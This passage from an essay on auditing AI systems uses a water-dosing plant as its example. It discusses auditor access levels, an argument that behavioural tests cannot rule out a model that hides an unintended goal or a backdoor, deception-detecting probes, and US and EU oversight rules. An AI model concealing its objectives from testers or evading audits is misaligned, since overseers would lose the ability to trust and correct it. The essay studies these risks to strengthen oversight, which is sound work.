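However, employing independent officials would not have been enough. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The aircraft had also passed every required check. Good Morning America quotes the House committee's chair as calling it "compliant and not safe".

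The Boeing case suggests that the water authority needs its own experts, and that those experts need protection when their managers want a different answer. Congress responded in 2020 with a law that limits self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthens whistleblower protections. But one disaster is weaker evidence than an experiment. Boeing's engineers made faulty technical assumptions that better incentives might not have corrected, and commercial flying became exceptionally safe while regulators delegated some certification work.

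### From outputs to the full model

An honest and competent auditor can still learn only what the access allows. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, use a scale of access from earlier research. Its first four levels would look like this at the waterworks:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
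| Outputs only | Enter river conditions and record the doses | Tests the supplier ran and left out |
| Documents | Read test logs, change records and the safety case | Anything the supplier did not write down |
| Partial internals | Measure the model's internal activity while it runs | How the training data shaped the model |
| Full model | Examine the weights, training data and training process | Problems that nobody yet knows how to find |

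A fifth level covers state bodies that use legal powers to verify a system, as in China.

An auditor usually needs both documents and outputs. The auditor needs the outputs to check that the logs are genuine, and the documents to tell whether the supplier reported its only trial or the best of fourteen.

The auditor also has to confirm that the system being tested is the one customers use. A developer may run many versions of a model, with different filters, tools and instructions. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate audit of one version can be misleading about the company as a whole, for example if an internal model has wider permissions than the public product.

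One proposal sets out four assurance levels, which differ in how much access auditors have and how long they spend. At the first, auditors spend a few weeks testing a system, mostly from outside. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but they largely take the company's statements at face value. At the second, they spend months on the audit, with partial access to the system's internals, along with documents and staff interviews. They can catch careless safety work and selective reporting, but probably not a hidden system or a skilful fraud. The third and fourth levels require full access and several years or continuous checking, and are meant to catch deliberate deception. Neither was feasible as of January 2026.

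EU law gives notified bodies, the outside assessors, fairly deep access. They can ask for further tests and, if other reasonable means have failed, demand the trained model and its parameters. The dosing system's supplier assesses its own system, so no notified body will make that demand.

### Can tests show that a hidden objective is absent?

Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests can't verify some claims about a model, however carefully auditors run them. Such tests can support limits on bias or on robustness to specified inputs, and a single success can show that a model has a certain ability. But they can't show that a model has no hidden objective, which is a goal that its developers didn't intend and that it conceals, because a model that conceals its goal perfectly during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

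Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If tests would never reveal such an objective, the auditor's estimate should still be 10% after a million clean tests. If one test in 1,000 would reveal it, 3,000 independent clean tests reduce the estimate to about 0.55%. Clean behavioural tests are therefore good evidence against hidden objectives that testing would sometimes reveal. But the auditor has to assume how often it would reveal them, because clean results can't establish that rate.

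Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks to show that governments rely on such evidence anyway. They compared the access that each one's evidence seems to require with the access that outside evaluators usually get. They rated 16 as partly checkable and three as not checkable with current access. Singapore's testing toolkit, AI Verify, did best because it mostly limits itself to properties that tests can measure. One United Nations resolution received no rating.

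These ratings depend heavily on judgement. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the primary legal text. They assign California's SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act the same kinds of access, but rate SB 53 as uncheckable and the AI Basic Act as partly checkable. By their own account, SB 53 explicitly requires only reports on risk assessments and incidents. They infer the claim that a model has no hidden objective from what they take the law to assume. They re-rated five doubtful cases to test their conclusion, but treated SB 53's rating as beyond dispute.

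The argument about concealment doesn't depend on the ratings, though, or on whether any government has asked about hidden objectives. It applies to any developer that offers clean test results as proof of good intentions.

Examining a model's internal activity might help detect deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes of this activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if only one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, about ten of every eleven flags would be false. The experiment also needed known examples of deception, and an unfamiliar kind might look different inside the model.

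They also cite a game in which teams searched a model for an objective that researchers had planted. Teams with interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal workings, did better than a team without access to the model's data. Because the teams differed in access as well as tools, the result supports giving auditors more access more strongly than it supports any particular method.

Seth and Sankarapu concede that interpretability is too immature to close the gap, and propose a voluntary pilot instead of a legal duty. A developer would state a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons. It would then supply three kinds of internal evidence:

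- a probe that detects when the model recognises such a request
- an experiment that alters parts of the model to see which ones the refusal depends on
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training

An outside team would try to reproduce the results and would publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. Agreement between three methods would be harder to fake than a good score on one, although a developer could still train a model to look right on all three. If the pilot fails, Seth and Sankarapu want governments to narrow the claims they ask for. This is sensible even before the pilot runs, because requiring companies to make a claim they can't prove encourages them to sign it without proof.

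For many high-risk systems, the auditor doesn't need to ask whether the model has hidden objectives. At the waterworks, the auditor can concentrate on the gate and ignore the model's intentions. Seth and Sankarapu reply to a similar objection that such controls limit risk only while they work, and provide no evidence about the model itself. For the waterworks, limiting the risk is what matters. Hidden objectives matter more for an agent with broad access to a company's computers, which a gate can't guard as well.

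### Outside checking in December 2026

The most prominent new checks apply to companies that develop frontier models, and none of them would send an outsider to the waterworks.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on risk assessments when they release new models, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They must describe how far outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to use any. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Under SB 53, the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for a developer's failure to follow its own framework, although Seth and Sankarapu mistakenly describe the law as having none. The penalties make false statements riskier, but someone still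 has to detect the falsehoods.

At the US federal level, outside checking is voluntary. A June 2026 order set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed a White House accord that includes independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

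The companies have since agreed on dates. Each is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, Reuters reports in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

Hiring an auditor is only a start. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the dated commitments specifies what the auditor can access or stops a company from choosing its own auditor. Evidence from Gujarat suggests that auditors chosen by the companies they audit are less likely to report bad results. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre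 expansion* (2026) reports a plan for a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The board could help if it has the power to check the auditors' work.

The EU has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. It can also restrict or withdraw a model and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A public authority can therefore obtain access that a private auditor would have to negotiate, but this provides no assurance about a model until someone examines it.

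No harmonised standards exist for these models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any. It instead points developers to a voluntary code of practice. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, companies that sign the code must undergo independent evaluation, at least if they can find qualified evaluators.

### Cost, expertise and secrets

*Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with great uncertainty, that an audit at its first level would cost $300,000 to $600,000. An audit at the second level would cost $1 million or more, and the highest two levels would cost several million dollars a year. A leading AI company can easily afford this, but a dosing supplier with twenty employees can't. Reviewing a gate of a few dozen lines should cost far less, though, and the supplier would pay for it only once per version. Even a $300,000 audit would cost $5,000 per waterworks if 60 of them used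 the same product.

Expertise may be scarcer than funding. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that probably only a few hundred people specialize in frontier safety evaluation. Many experts also own shares in the companies that need auditing. The paper proposes barring lead auditors from holding such shares but letting other experts contribute if they disclose theirs, which is a reasonable compromise while the field is small. Random assignment of auditors also has to wait until there are enough qualified firms, since a specialist in biological risks would be a poor choice to inspect a pump controller.

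Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. An auditor who works for two competitors could leak one company's methods to the other. Every copy of a model's weights gives thieves another target, and a thief who gets the weights can run the model without the developer's monitors. At least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen. At the waterworks, a thorough report on how to get past the gate would also help an attacker.

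These are better reasons to control access than to refuse it. Companies preparing for a merger already let outsiders read secret files in isolated rooms, and AI auditors could work on monitored computers at the developer's premises. A developer can also split the work so that no auditor sees everything. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that keep data sealed while the computer uses it, could let an auditor test a model without copying it. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small systems not in commercial use. Seth and Sankarapu think it is workable for models of up to about 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest.

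If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the missing evidence is unfavourable, as auditing standards in finance allow. Otherwise a company could improve its assessment by hiding its worst test results.

### Matching the checker to the claim

Rules should let providers assess themselves only where a failure would do limited harm or the buyer can easily check the claim. Where lives depend on the claim, such as the number of hazardous doses reaching a town, the authority should assign an auditor from a list of qualified firms and pay the auditor from a fund that all providers contribute to. The authority should also have a second team repeat a random sample of the tests. It should make the final decision itself, and its experts should be able to put their objections on the public record if managers overrule them.

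An auditor's access should depend on the claim being checked. To check the dosing system's failure rate, the auditor needs to choose the test conditions and see the records of every earlier trial. To check the gate, the auditor needs its full code and permission to attack it at the plant. If the supplier relies on a claim that a language model has no backdoor, the auditor needs the training records and the model. A supplier that won't give that access should have to drop the claim and show that the town is safe even if the model has a backdoor.

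The auditor's public summary should state who chose and paid the auditor, which version the auditor examined, what access the provider refused, and which claims remain unchecked. The authority should also receive the full report, including any working attacks, and store it where neither the supplier's network nor the plant's can reach it.
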